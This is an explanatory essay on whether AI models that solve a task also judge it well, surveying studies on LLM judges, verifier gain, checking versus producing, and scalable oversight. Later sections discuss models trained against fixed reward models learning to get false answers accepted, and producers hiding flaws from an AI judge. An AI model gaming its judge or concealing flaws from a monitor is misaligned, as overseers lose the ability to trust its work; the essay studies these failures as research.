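# Does performing a task make an AI a better judge of others doing it?

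## Performing, judging and how a judge is scored

AI systems now check much of the work that other AI systems produce. One language model writes a proof, a program or an exam answer, and a second model, which researchers call a judge, gives a verdict on it. Whoever sets up the check must decide whether the judge should be a performer, which does this kind of task itself, or a judge-only evaluator, which is trained or used only to assess.

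A system that only looks for errors can sometimes check a maths proof better than models that also solve such problems. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes one such case. Liu and two co-authors had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, found nothing wrong with an early draft. OSVerify, a system built only for reviewing, found an error, even though it was running on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

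One anecdote is weak evidence, and Liu contributed to both the proof and OSVerify. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a somewhat larger set of cases in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They ran OSVerify on eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found a mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes. Human experts confirmed them, though the main results still held after correction. But Liu is a co-author of this paper too, and the set-ups being compared differ in much more than whether the reviewer can prove theorems.

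### What a judge does

A judge can read one answer and give it a mark, or accept or reject it. It can also read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls the first method direct assessment and the second pairwise comparison.

Scoring answers one at a time can hide real differences between them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When the same judge had to compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, it recovered some of the lost differences. But direct comparison makes it harder to tell whether performing a task improves judging. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Before You Judge* that a judge given two answers faces something like a multiple-choice question, so judging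 starts to turn into solving. They therefore had their judges assess one answer at a time.

A judge's marks can also be used to train another model, and a judge used this way is called a reward model. The other model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, for example, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1, then used the judge's marks to train a model to prove theorems. A judge's mistakes do more harm here than in a one-off review, because the model in training can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

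A judge may also have to assess work that is beyond its own ability. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI whose work people cannot fully check themselves, often with help from other AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two older definitions. Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as how to make a limited amount of human oversight go far enough in training. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes less capable AI systems overseeing more capable ones. The same difficulty arises in training because the reward may have to come from a supervisor less able than the model it trains, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026)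 notes.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires any oversight mechanism to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses. That requirement looks very hard to meet if only a system that can do a task can judge it well. But if judging is partly a separate skill, an overseer could get better at it without first becoming as good at the task as the system it oversees.

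### Four senses of "performing"

OSVerify reviewed the Manin proof and did nothing else, but the model inside it, GPT-5.6 Sol, can do research mathematics. Liu also credits the model, in a different set-up, with finding a counterexample in combinatorics in five hours. Whether OSVerify counts as a performer here therefore depends on what "performing" means, and the word covers at least four things.

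The plainest sense of performing a task is ability, meaning that a system gets such problems right when it answers them itself. Its solver accuracy is the share it gets right.

Training history is distinct from ability, since a system can acquire an ability without being trained for it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each of three small models in two ways. One version was rewarded for solving maths problems, and the other was rewarded only for correctly judging its own solutions. Across six sets of maths problems, the largest model solved 38.9% after training to solve and 38.4% after training to judge. The two smaller models did slightly better after training to judge. The two versions of each model therefore had nearly equal ability but different training histories. Those histories still overlapped, because both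 versions started from a model that could already do some maths, and the judging version kept writing the solutions it judged.

Performing can also mean that the judge solves the particular problem itself before it looks at the answer. This is different from being good at the task, since a capable model may skip this step and a weak one may take it. Lin and colleagues call the method self-reference and illustrate it with a simple arithmetic problem. Leo has 20 apples, gives away half, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. The judge compares its own earlier answer, 17, with another model's answer, 11. This works well when the judge can solve the problem. A judge that had also answered 11 would still have performed the task, but its own answer would give it a reason to accept the wrong one.

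Finally, the judge may be the same model that wrote the work, or a similar one, even if it has not worked on the problem in the current session. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of a proof-writing system in which one model wrote the proofs and a separate call to the same model checked them. The checking call had no access to the working behind the proof, yet it often missed subtle flaws, though the paper gives no count. The paper attributes the misses to shared habits of reasoning. It is also common for the judge to be a different but similar model, as when a large model grades the output of a smaller one from the same family.

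In ordinary use, these senses tend to apply together. A company that asks its coding model to review code has probably picked a system that can code, was trained to code and perhaps wrote the code under review. Any of these could explain why the reviews turn out well or badly.

### The argument for performers

The intuition behind trusting the problem-solver can be set out in two premises and a conclusion.

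1. Doing a task well requires knowledge of what makes the work right.
2. Judging the work uses the same knowledge.
3. So those who do the task judge it better than those who only evaluate.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice of using strong models as judges as resting on an implicit assumption that a model able to solve a problem can also judge a solution to it. Lin and colleagues start from the knowledge that solving and judging share, then test question by question whether the two abilities go together.

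Premise 1 fails if a system can get things right without knowing why they are right. Shao and colleagues argue that this happens in mathematics. A model can reach the correct final number through bad logic or errors that happen to cancel, and training that rewards only the final number will reward those solutions too. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way often call invalid proofs valid, even where the flaw is obvious. The objection seems weaker when the task is to write a proof rather than find a number, because it is harder to see how someone could write proofs well while having no idea what a valid step is.

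Premise 2 fails if judging requires something that doing does not. Mao and colleagues had four leading models mark 224 real exam answers by high-school students. Such models solve high-school maths almost perfectly, and these were also given the reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme, so it is very unlikely that they marked badly because they didn't know the right answer. Even so, the best model was off by two points or more on 26.3% of the answers, while a second human marker, on a sample of 50, was never that far from the first. All four models came closer to the experts' marks on machine-written answers to the same problems, which suggests that part of the skill is following someone else's unfamiliar reasoning. Newer models have replaced these four, so the size of the gap may well have changed. The premise can also fail in the evaluator's favour, if checking needs less knowledge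 than doing.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that those who only evaluate lack the knowledge in question, but they might have acquired it another way, for instance by training on verdicts. The second is that performers use what they know when they judge. Shao and colleagues found that when their theorem-proving model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate judge easily found flaws. The prover starts out as a copy of the judge. Later training may have removed some of the judge's knowledge, but it seems at least as likely that the prover still had it and failed to apply it to its own work.

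### Scoring a judge

To say that one judge is better than another takes a measure, and the obvious one, accuracy, can mislead. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, so that out of 100 answers 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Two judges sort them:

- Judge A accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.
- Judge B accepts 70% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

A judge's true acceptance rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are correct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced verifier gain, which is precision minus the solver's own accuracy.

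| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 60 | 54 | 42 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | 16 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Precision | 54 of 70, about 77% | 42 of 46, about 91% |
| Verifier gain | about 17 points | about 31 points |

If the solver is right with probability s, and the judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, the judge's precision is st / (st + (1 − s)f).

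The two judges are equally accurate. But suppose the solver keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. Without a judge, the solver is right 60% of the time. The answers A accepts are right about 77% of the time, and those B accepts about 91%. Verifier gain measures this improvement over the solver alone. A judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60% here but a gain of zero. Any other judge that accepts right and wrong answers at equal rates also has zero gain. The gain depends on the solver too. If the solver is already right 95% of the time, a judge can add at most 5 points, so a fair comparison of two judges has to use the same answers for both.

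B is worse than A for some purposes, because it rejects 18 right answers where A rejects 6, and the solver needs about 2.2 attempts per accepted answer instead of 1.4. This matters little if a new attempt takes a few seconds of computing, but a lot if the rejected answer was a rare discovery. Nie and colleagues are concerned with discoveries, so they limit the share of right answers that a judge may reject, and then look for the judge that rejects the most wrong ones. If the limit is 10%, only A qualifies.

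Accuracy is a worse guide to a judge's usefulness when right answers are scarce. If the solver is right only 5% of the time, a judge that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless. With their acceptance rates unchanged, A would be about 62% accurate and B 89%. A human expert reading only the answers the judge accepted would read more than nine for each right one under A, and fewer than four under B.

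Papers use different names for these rates, and sometimes use the same name for different quantities. An and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0 out of 17 for the checking part of QED, which accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. Experts agreed with all 17. This figure describes precision because its denominator is the number of accepted proofs. The false acceptance rate would use the number of wrong proofs instead. The result is good, but the sample is small, since a judge wrong in 15% of its acceptances would still be right 17 times in a row about 6% of the time. The true acceptance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

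## When checking an answer is easier than producing one

Judging a piece of work sometimes takes less knowledge than doing it, although the argument for performers assumes that both take the same knowledge. Sudoku is an obvious example. A finished 9-by-9 grid is right if it keeps the printed clues and has each digit from 1 to 9 once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box. Someone who has never managed to finish a puzzle can check all 27 rows, columns and boxes in a few minutes. Finding the grid is much harder. A puzzle with 30 clues leaves 51 empty cells, and there are about 5 × 10^48 ways to fill them. Experienced solvers know how to rule out almost all of these without trying them, but someone checking the grid doesn't need that skill.

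### Searching and checking

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem takes, generalizes this point. Roughly, a problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. NP includes Sudoku on grids of any size and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to each variable to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Every known method for solving either puzzle can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, which would follow if P and NP are different.

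According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), producing an answer is harder than evaluating one because it requires searching a vast space of possibilities. Anyone with a quick check can therefore solve the problem slowly, by trying candidates until one passes. A good performer can search faster, but that skill doesn't help a judge who already has a finished answer to check.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to chains of deduction. Writing a proof requires finding steps that lead from the assumptions to the conclusion, while checking it only requires seeing whether each step follows. This seems right for formal proofs, but proofs in ordinary prose leave out steps, and a checker who has to fill them in is doing some of the prover's work.

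Other tasks don't seem to have a shortcut for checking. If someone answers that Garmisch-Partenkirchen hosted the 1936 Winter Olympics, nothing in the answer shows that it is right, so the judge seems to need to know the same fact. Lu and colleagues also put matrix multiplication in this group, because checking a product seems to require computing it again.

Checking a matrix product can take less work than computing it. To check whether A times B equals C, a computer can pick a random list x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. For n-by-n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the usual way of computing the product, and it catches a wrong product at least half the time. Running the check twenty times with new random lists brings the chance of missing an error below one in a million. But twenty checks save work only when n is above about 60, and a language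 model would have to know the method and carry it out without mistakes.

### Measuring the gap

These arguments are about computation, and a language model may not carry out a check even when an easy one exists. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models actually gain from checking. They define the generation-verification gap between a model f that writes answers and a model g that checks them:

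gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average score of f's answers, such as the share that are right. û_g is the mark g gives to an answer, and w turns that mark into a weight. In the simplest case, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected answers get 0. f[w(û_g)] is what remains of f's answers after g filters them.

When the checker gives yes-or-no verdicts on a single problem, the gap equals verifier gain. In their worked example, three of a model's five answers are right, or 60%. The checker accepts two of those and one wrong answer, so 66.7% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 6.7 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest possible improvement. Here that is 6.7 points out of 40, or about 17%.

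For each problem, they drew 128 answers from a model and asked for one verdict on each. They used base models, which have had no training beyond the initial training on text. In one experiment, they paired every size of Qwen-2 model with every other, as writer and as checker, on school maths word problems. The checker reasoned about each answer, then marked it from 1 to 10. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

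| Writer | 0.5B checker | 1.5B checker | 7B checker | 72B checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

A more capable checker improves results more, whichever model wrote the answers, but the gains generally shrink as the writer becomes more capable. When the smallest model filtered the largest model's answers, the results got worse. Song and colleagues say the gains fall down each column because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. Some of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that is usually right has less room to improve. But *Variation in Verification*, which covers 12 benchmarks and 15 models, also found that weak models' errors are easier to detect.

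These results show that checking takes some ability of its own, but they don't show which ability makes a big checker better, because bigger models also solve better. The smallest models solved a fair number of the problems but gained nothing from checking their own work under nearly every method. Above that size, the relative gap grew with training computation, at least with some methods of checking. Lu and colleagues found that this growth does not carry over to newer reasoning models, which already check themselves while solving.

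### Where the gap appears and where it vanishes

Filtering their own Sudoku answers didn't help three of the four Qwen-2 models that Song and colleagues tested, although complexity theory suggests that Sudoku should show the largest gap between checking and solving. The 288 puzzles used 4-by-4 grids, so checking an answer meant checking only 12 groups of four cells. The largest model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but filtering its attempts raised its share of correct answers by 17 points, to about 26%.

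So a model that was bad at the task was still a useful judge of it, which is evidence against the premise. But it was not a reliable judge, since about three in four of the answers it accepted were wrong. The smaller models' failure is harder to explain, because most models gained from checking maths, where the theoretical advantage of checking is less clear. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen plenty of maths checking in training and very little Sudoku checking. This is a guess after the fact, but it seems plausible, since a model has to learn even an easy check.

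On trivia, the gap almost disappeared. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of 3,610 questions correctly, and filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

Lu and colleagues found a similar division across nine sets of problems. They tested base models and models with further training, and had models judge their own answers as well as answers from other model families. On Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of maths problems, judging accuracy was high relative to solving accuracy, and verifier gains were larger. Gains were smaller for matrix multiplication, common-sense questions, graduate-level science questions, and two sets of exam questions in the sciences and social sciences. Their explanation for the knowledge questions is that judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one. They noticed the two groups after plotting the results, and nine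 tasks is not many, so the boundary between the groups is tentative.

They also found that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to judge. This fits with the division by task type, because hard mathematics is harder to check than easy arithmetic, but at a given level of difficulty a judge may still do better on mathematics than on trivia.

Judging work can be easier than producing it even when there is no right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that two small models could pick out pieces of their own creative writing that were better than their typical attempt. The benefit grew with the number of attempts, and the larger model gained more. But these results depend heavily on how quality is measured.

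### How a gap opens and closes for facts

People can often recognise a name they can't recall, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found something similar in language models by following individual facts through training. The trivia result, by contrast, suggests that judging a fact and recalling it are the same ability.

Researchers trained eight open models from four families on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text only stated each fact in various wordings. As training went on, the researchers asked each model to supply the answer, confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one. With very little exposure to the facts, the models did none of these well. With more exposure, they could judge proposed answers but still rarely produced the right one. With enough exposure, most models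 could do both, though one small model, Phi-4 Mini, never closed the gap between judging and producing answers.

The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to judge those answers declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The models could no longer do a task they had once learned, but they still judged it fairly well.

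Changing a fact had a different effect. When the new training text replaced the old answer with another, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too. A model can therefore answer a question correctly but be a bad judge of answers to it, and a test that only asks the question would miss this.

Commercial models show traces of the same pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people write about them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown the right score, it accepted it 80% of the time. Even if it accepted every right score it could produce, it must also have accepted at least 60% of the right scores it couldn't produce, compared with 12% of wrong scores. So it seems to recognize some scores it can't recall. This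 result is less impressive if the wrong scores were implausible, because those are easy to reject.

Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia, most likely because their models were judging their own answers. A model's own wrong answer is the one it found most plausible, so it is probably the hardest for the model to reject. Davidson and colleagues instead supplied the wrong answers themselves. Their results also suggest that a gap appears only for facts the model has half learned, and an average over thousands of questions could easily hide such a gap.

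### Learning to judge without learning to perform

A model trained on a task might still need to learn to do it in order to judge it, even if checking is easier in principle. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this is not so for one type of judge. An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities supply the marks. Its mark for an answer y to a question x is

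r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π is the model after training, π₀ is the model before training, and β is a positive constant. An answer gets a high score if training has made the model more likely to write it. Some researchers had suspected that these judges do worse than ordinary reward models because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

The theorem shows that a judge can mark every right answer at least δ above every wrong one even if the total probability of writing a right answer has grown by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). This is possible because the mark depends only on how much an answer's probability has changed. Suppose a model starts with one chance in a trillion of writing a right answer, and training multiplies the probability of each right answer by about 20 while leaving the wrong answers almost as they were. Every right answer now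 has a mark about 3β higher than every wrong one. The model can rank any right answer above any wrong one, but its chance of writing a right answer is still only about 20 in a trillion.

Razin and colleagues also state this in terms of complexity theory. They call a model an efficient generator if its chance of writing a right answer shrinks no faster than one over a fixed power of the question's length, so a reasonable number of attempts should produce one. A model that was not an efficient generator before training need not become one to judge answers, however large the margin δ.

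The theorem proves only that such a judge can exist, and training might not find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding one is hard in the same sense as solving a Sudoku, but checking one is easy. Each training example gave a network and two orderings of its points, one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward model ranked the correct ordering higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. When asked to write a cycle, the implicit reward model never produced a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

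This is a very clear but artificial case of a judge that can't perform the task. An ordering fails if any two neighbouring points in it have no link between them, so the judge may only have had to look for a missing link. Few real pieces of work have just one kind of flaw that is visible in one place. The experiment refutes the claim that judging a task always requires the ability to perform it, but it is weak evidence about how often judges can do without that ability in practice.

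### When checking is the harder job

Some recent studies find that models are less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that this was often the case for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were otherwise correct. Giving them explicit marking criteria helped.

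When a question has only one right answer, a model should be able to judge answers at least as accurately as it produces them. It could use self-reference, accepting only answers that match its own, and its verdict would be right whenever its own answer was. A model that judges less accurately than that is failing to use an ability it has. Such a result is good evidence that a capable performer can be a careless judge, but it doesn't do much to show that checking is harder in itself.

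In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) tested two models on a task that required no recall. The models answered questions from a passage they were given, then judged their own answers with the passage still available. On three of four sets of questions, they were more accurate at answering than at judging. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on different parts of its input. The models attended to the passage three to five times less when judging than when answering, and hardly attended to the proposed answer at all. This would explain their lower accuracy at judging, though attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses. Because the models were judging their own answers, some of the difficulty may come from having written them rather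 than from judging itself.

Both studies gave the judge a task with a definite right answer. Much real work has no such standard, so the judge has to supply one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepts that verification is typically easier than production, but points out that this holds when the criteria already exist. Writing the criteria is itself a production task. For example, test suites written by models tend to reject correct programs that take an unexpected approach. *The Verification Horizon* argues that for AI systems that write code, checking is now becoming harder than producing. These systems produce complicated programs with little difficulty, but it is hard to tell whether a program does what the person wanted.

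### A checker has to handle every input

The blog post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that using complexity theory to show that checking is easier than solving is nearly circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples like Sudoku and 3SAT only show that checking is easier than solving for problems that are easy to check.

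The post's example is a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop. A comment under the post gives the less extreme example of multiplying two large primes. The multiplication is easy, but someone who sees only the product would apparently have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. In both cases the producer can choose an easy instance, while the checker has to deal with whatever instance it is given. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) makes the same observation about grammars. A system that writes sentences has some choice over them, while for a system that recognises sentences, the input determines how hard the task is.

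Another commenter replies that a judge can send back anything it can't follow. For example, a judge that accepts only programs with no loops and no function that calls itself would never pass a program that runs forever. The judge could also require the producer to supply a proof with the work, and would then only need to check the proof. This is a good reply where clear work is available, but the judge will reject a lot of correct work that is merely hard to follow, and some valuable work may have no simple version.

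The reply is weaker against a producer that wants to deceive the judge, because the judge won't know to send back work that looks clear but has a hidden flaw. The commenter answers that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so a second AI system could look for flaws. The commenter had read entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once they were explained. The opposing view is that people would rarely notice the flaws that are hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Establishing that a program has no flaws is also much harder than confirming a particular one. The disagreement is therefore about whether the second system can find what the first has hidden, and a judge's skill at checking claims does not settle that.

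Training can create the same difficulty without any intent to deceive. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says a good verifier must be accurate, need few resources, and be robust under optimisation, meaning that a model trained against it can't learn to get false claims accepted. It argues that such verifiers exist only where there are formal rules, as with proof-checking software, running a program, or the rules of a game. A short program that checks Sudoku grids would qualify, since no amount of training will make a wrong grid satisfy the rules. A language model that checks the same grids might not, because training another model against it could turn up wrong grids that it accepts. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of failure in 2023 for reward models that stay fixed while another model trains against them. The scores from the reward models kept rising, while the true quality of the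 answers rose for a time and then fell.

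## Whether models that solve better also judge better

A model can sometimes judge work on a task it can't perform, but people choosing a judge usually choose among several models that can all do the task to some degree. The simplest policy is to pick the best performer, and comparisons between models mostly support this. Comparisons between questions suggest that solving a particular problem helps a model judge answers to it, but less than the raw figures imply.

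### Comparing one model with another

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured how well 11 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters solved problems and judged answers. Each model answered questions from MATH500 (maths problems), MMLU (factual exam questions) and MBPP+ (short programs), then compared its own answers with those of seven other models. Its judging accuracy was how often it picked the right answer when exactly one of the two was right. The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line.

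Part of this correlation may come from the design, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. If every judge picked its own answer without reading either, and the other model were right half the time, independently of the judge, each judge would pick the right answer as often as it solved the problem. A model that solved 80% of problems would score 80% as a judge, and the correlation would be perfect without any judging. The real models did read the answers, but the stronger ones also tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong, so the figures probably overstate the link.

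Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had models judge answers that came mostly from other models. They used open-ended chat requests, which have no single right answer, so GPT-4o's preferences served as the standard. They ranked 15 models as generators, by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and as evaluators, by how closely their choices between pairs of answers agreed with GPT-4o's. The correlation between the two rankings, which they call generation-evaluation consistency, was 0.839 on the AlpacaEval requests and 0.971 on the more technical Arena-Hard requests.

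GPT-4o compared each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. Liu and colleagues tested judging only on the pairs where its choice stayed the same, which excluded 58.3% of all pairs on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. With every pair included, the correlations fell to 0.743 and 0.793.

The filter is reasonable because when GPT-4o's choice depends on the order of the answers, agreeing with it is no sign of skill, and this noise hides real differences between judges. But the pairs that remain probably have a clear winner, so the lower figures are more relevant to someone who needs a judge for close calls.

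Both rankings also depend on how GPT-4o rates answers. A model that favors the same kinds of answers will write ones that GPT-4o rates highly, and will rate other models' answers as GPT-4o does, even if neither is a good judge of quality. Liu and colleagues have better evidence, based on human votes. They ranked 23 models only by judging ability, then compared this ranking with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the answers they prefer. The better judges generally wrote answers that people preferred. The correlation between the rankings was 0.856 when judging was measured against GPT-4o's judgments and 0.885 when it was measured against Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

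There were exceptions, such as Gemma 2 27B, which ranked above Mistral Small 24B in Chatbot Arena but scored only 47.9 to Mistral Small's 73.8 when their judgments were compared with GPT-4o's. Liu and colleagues also warn that training a model specifically to judge could raise its rank as a judge without improving its answers. The correlation they found among general-purpose models may therefore not hold when specialist judges are included.

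### Solving and judging the same hard questions

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared solving and judging on questions with definite right answers. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each, kept the questions on which it was only sometimes right, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Since one model wrote both answers in a pair, a judge couldn't do well by preferring one model's style. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

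Four of the models also tried to solve the questions themselves.

| | Solved, all questions | Judged, all questions | Solved, coding | Judged, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Across all the questions, the four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges. Each model's two percentages are also close, but this matters less because guessing helps a judge more than a solver. A judge picks between two answers, while a solver may face ten options or have to write a program. A judge that sees the two answers in both orders and guesses afresh each time will be right both times in a quarter of cases, which is about how well Gemini 1.5 Pro judged code.

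All four models were better at writing code than at judging it, but better at judging mathematics than at solving it. GPT-4o, for example, solved 58.9% of the maths questions but judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly. *Hard2Verify* (2025) also found that when three leading models checked their own proofs step by step, they consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have caught some of their own mistakes.

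The coding result is based on only 42 pairs, and Claude's drop is from 37 questions to 27. The result also seems to reflect a weakness in those models rather than a general difficulty with judging code. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, got all 42 coding pairs right when set to high effort.

The ranking of judges also changed with which model wrote the answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answer pairs, its accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%, below GPT-4o's 53.9%, although Claude was the better solver. The method selects questions that the model writing the pairs answers inconsistently, so the pairs are especially hard for that model to judge. A fair comparison of two judges should therefore use answers from a third model.

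Specialist judges did weaken the link between solving and judging, as Liu and colleagues feared. A reward model that the company Skywork built from Llama 3.1 8B got 62.3% of the pairs right, nearly as many as Claude, while Llama 3.1 8B itself got 40.9%. The comparison somewhat favors the reward model, which scores each answer separately, so changing their order can't change its verdict. On coding, the reward model got exactly 50%, the same as chance.

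### Comparing one question with another

A strong model might judge well because it is generally capable, not because it has solved the problem it is judging. To tell these explanations apart, researchers compare how well the same model judges answers to questions it can and can't solve.

Models appear to judge solutions much better when they can solve the problem themselves. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) had GPT-4 and GPT-5 attempt 800 maths problems. Separately, the models had to find the first wrong step in a solution to each problem or report that there was none. On the harder of the two problem sets, GPT-5 judged 70.5% of the solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself, and 24.6% when it hadn't. The gap was between 34 and 46 percentage points for both models on both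 sets.

But both models usually reported no error. They correctly judged 73–97% of the sound solutions but only 5–10% of the flawed ones. A problem that GPT-5 fails is probably hard for other solvers too, so the solutions to those problems were probably flawed more often. If so, a judge that rarely reports errors will do badly on them regardless of its ability. GPT-5 also solved only 30.5% of the harder problems, which is suspiciously low for that model, so the scoring may have marked some of its right answers as wrong.

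Lin and colleagues tested this effect with 11 judges and 21 tasks. Three weaker models wrote answers, and each judge answered the same questions and marked the weaker models' answers. Lin and colleagues scored the verdicts by F1, an average of precision and the true acceptance rate that falls closer to the lower of the two. On MMLU Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 88.8% on questions it answered correctly and 32.7% on the rest. The other ten judges showed the same pattern.

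An invented example shows how this can happen even when knowing the answer makes no difference to the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whether or not it can solve the question. The weaker model gets 80 of 100 questions right when the judge can solve them, and 20 of 100 when it can't.

| | Judge can solve | Judge can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
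| Wrong answers rejected | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 84% | 66% |
| F1 | 90% | 51% |

The judge behaves the same way in both columns, but it looks much worse in the second because that column has more wrong answers. The judge is better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones.

The real judges also called answers correct too often, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU Pro and by 23 to 36 points on a set of writing tasks. Even on MMLU Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% at judging other models' wrong answers.

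### Removing the effect of the answer

Lin and colleagues used partial correlation to correct for this. For each question they recorded three things as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- G: the judge's own answer is right.
- J: the judge's verdict is right.
- A: the answer under judgment is right.

They then calculated the correlation between each pair, and combined the three:

r(G, J | A) = ( r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A) ) / √( (1 − r(G,A)²) · (1 − r(J,A)²) )

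The product in the numerator is the correlation that solving and judging would have if they were connected only through the answer. Subtracting it leaves any remaining link. In the invented example, r(G,A) is 0.60 and r(J,A) is about 0.35, so their product is about 0.21. This matches r(G,J), so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be, and the positive r(G,J) is not evidence that solving helps.

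Lin and colleagues report 33 partial correlations for the real judges, one for each judge on each of three sets of questions. All 33 were positive, but 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

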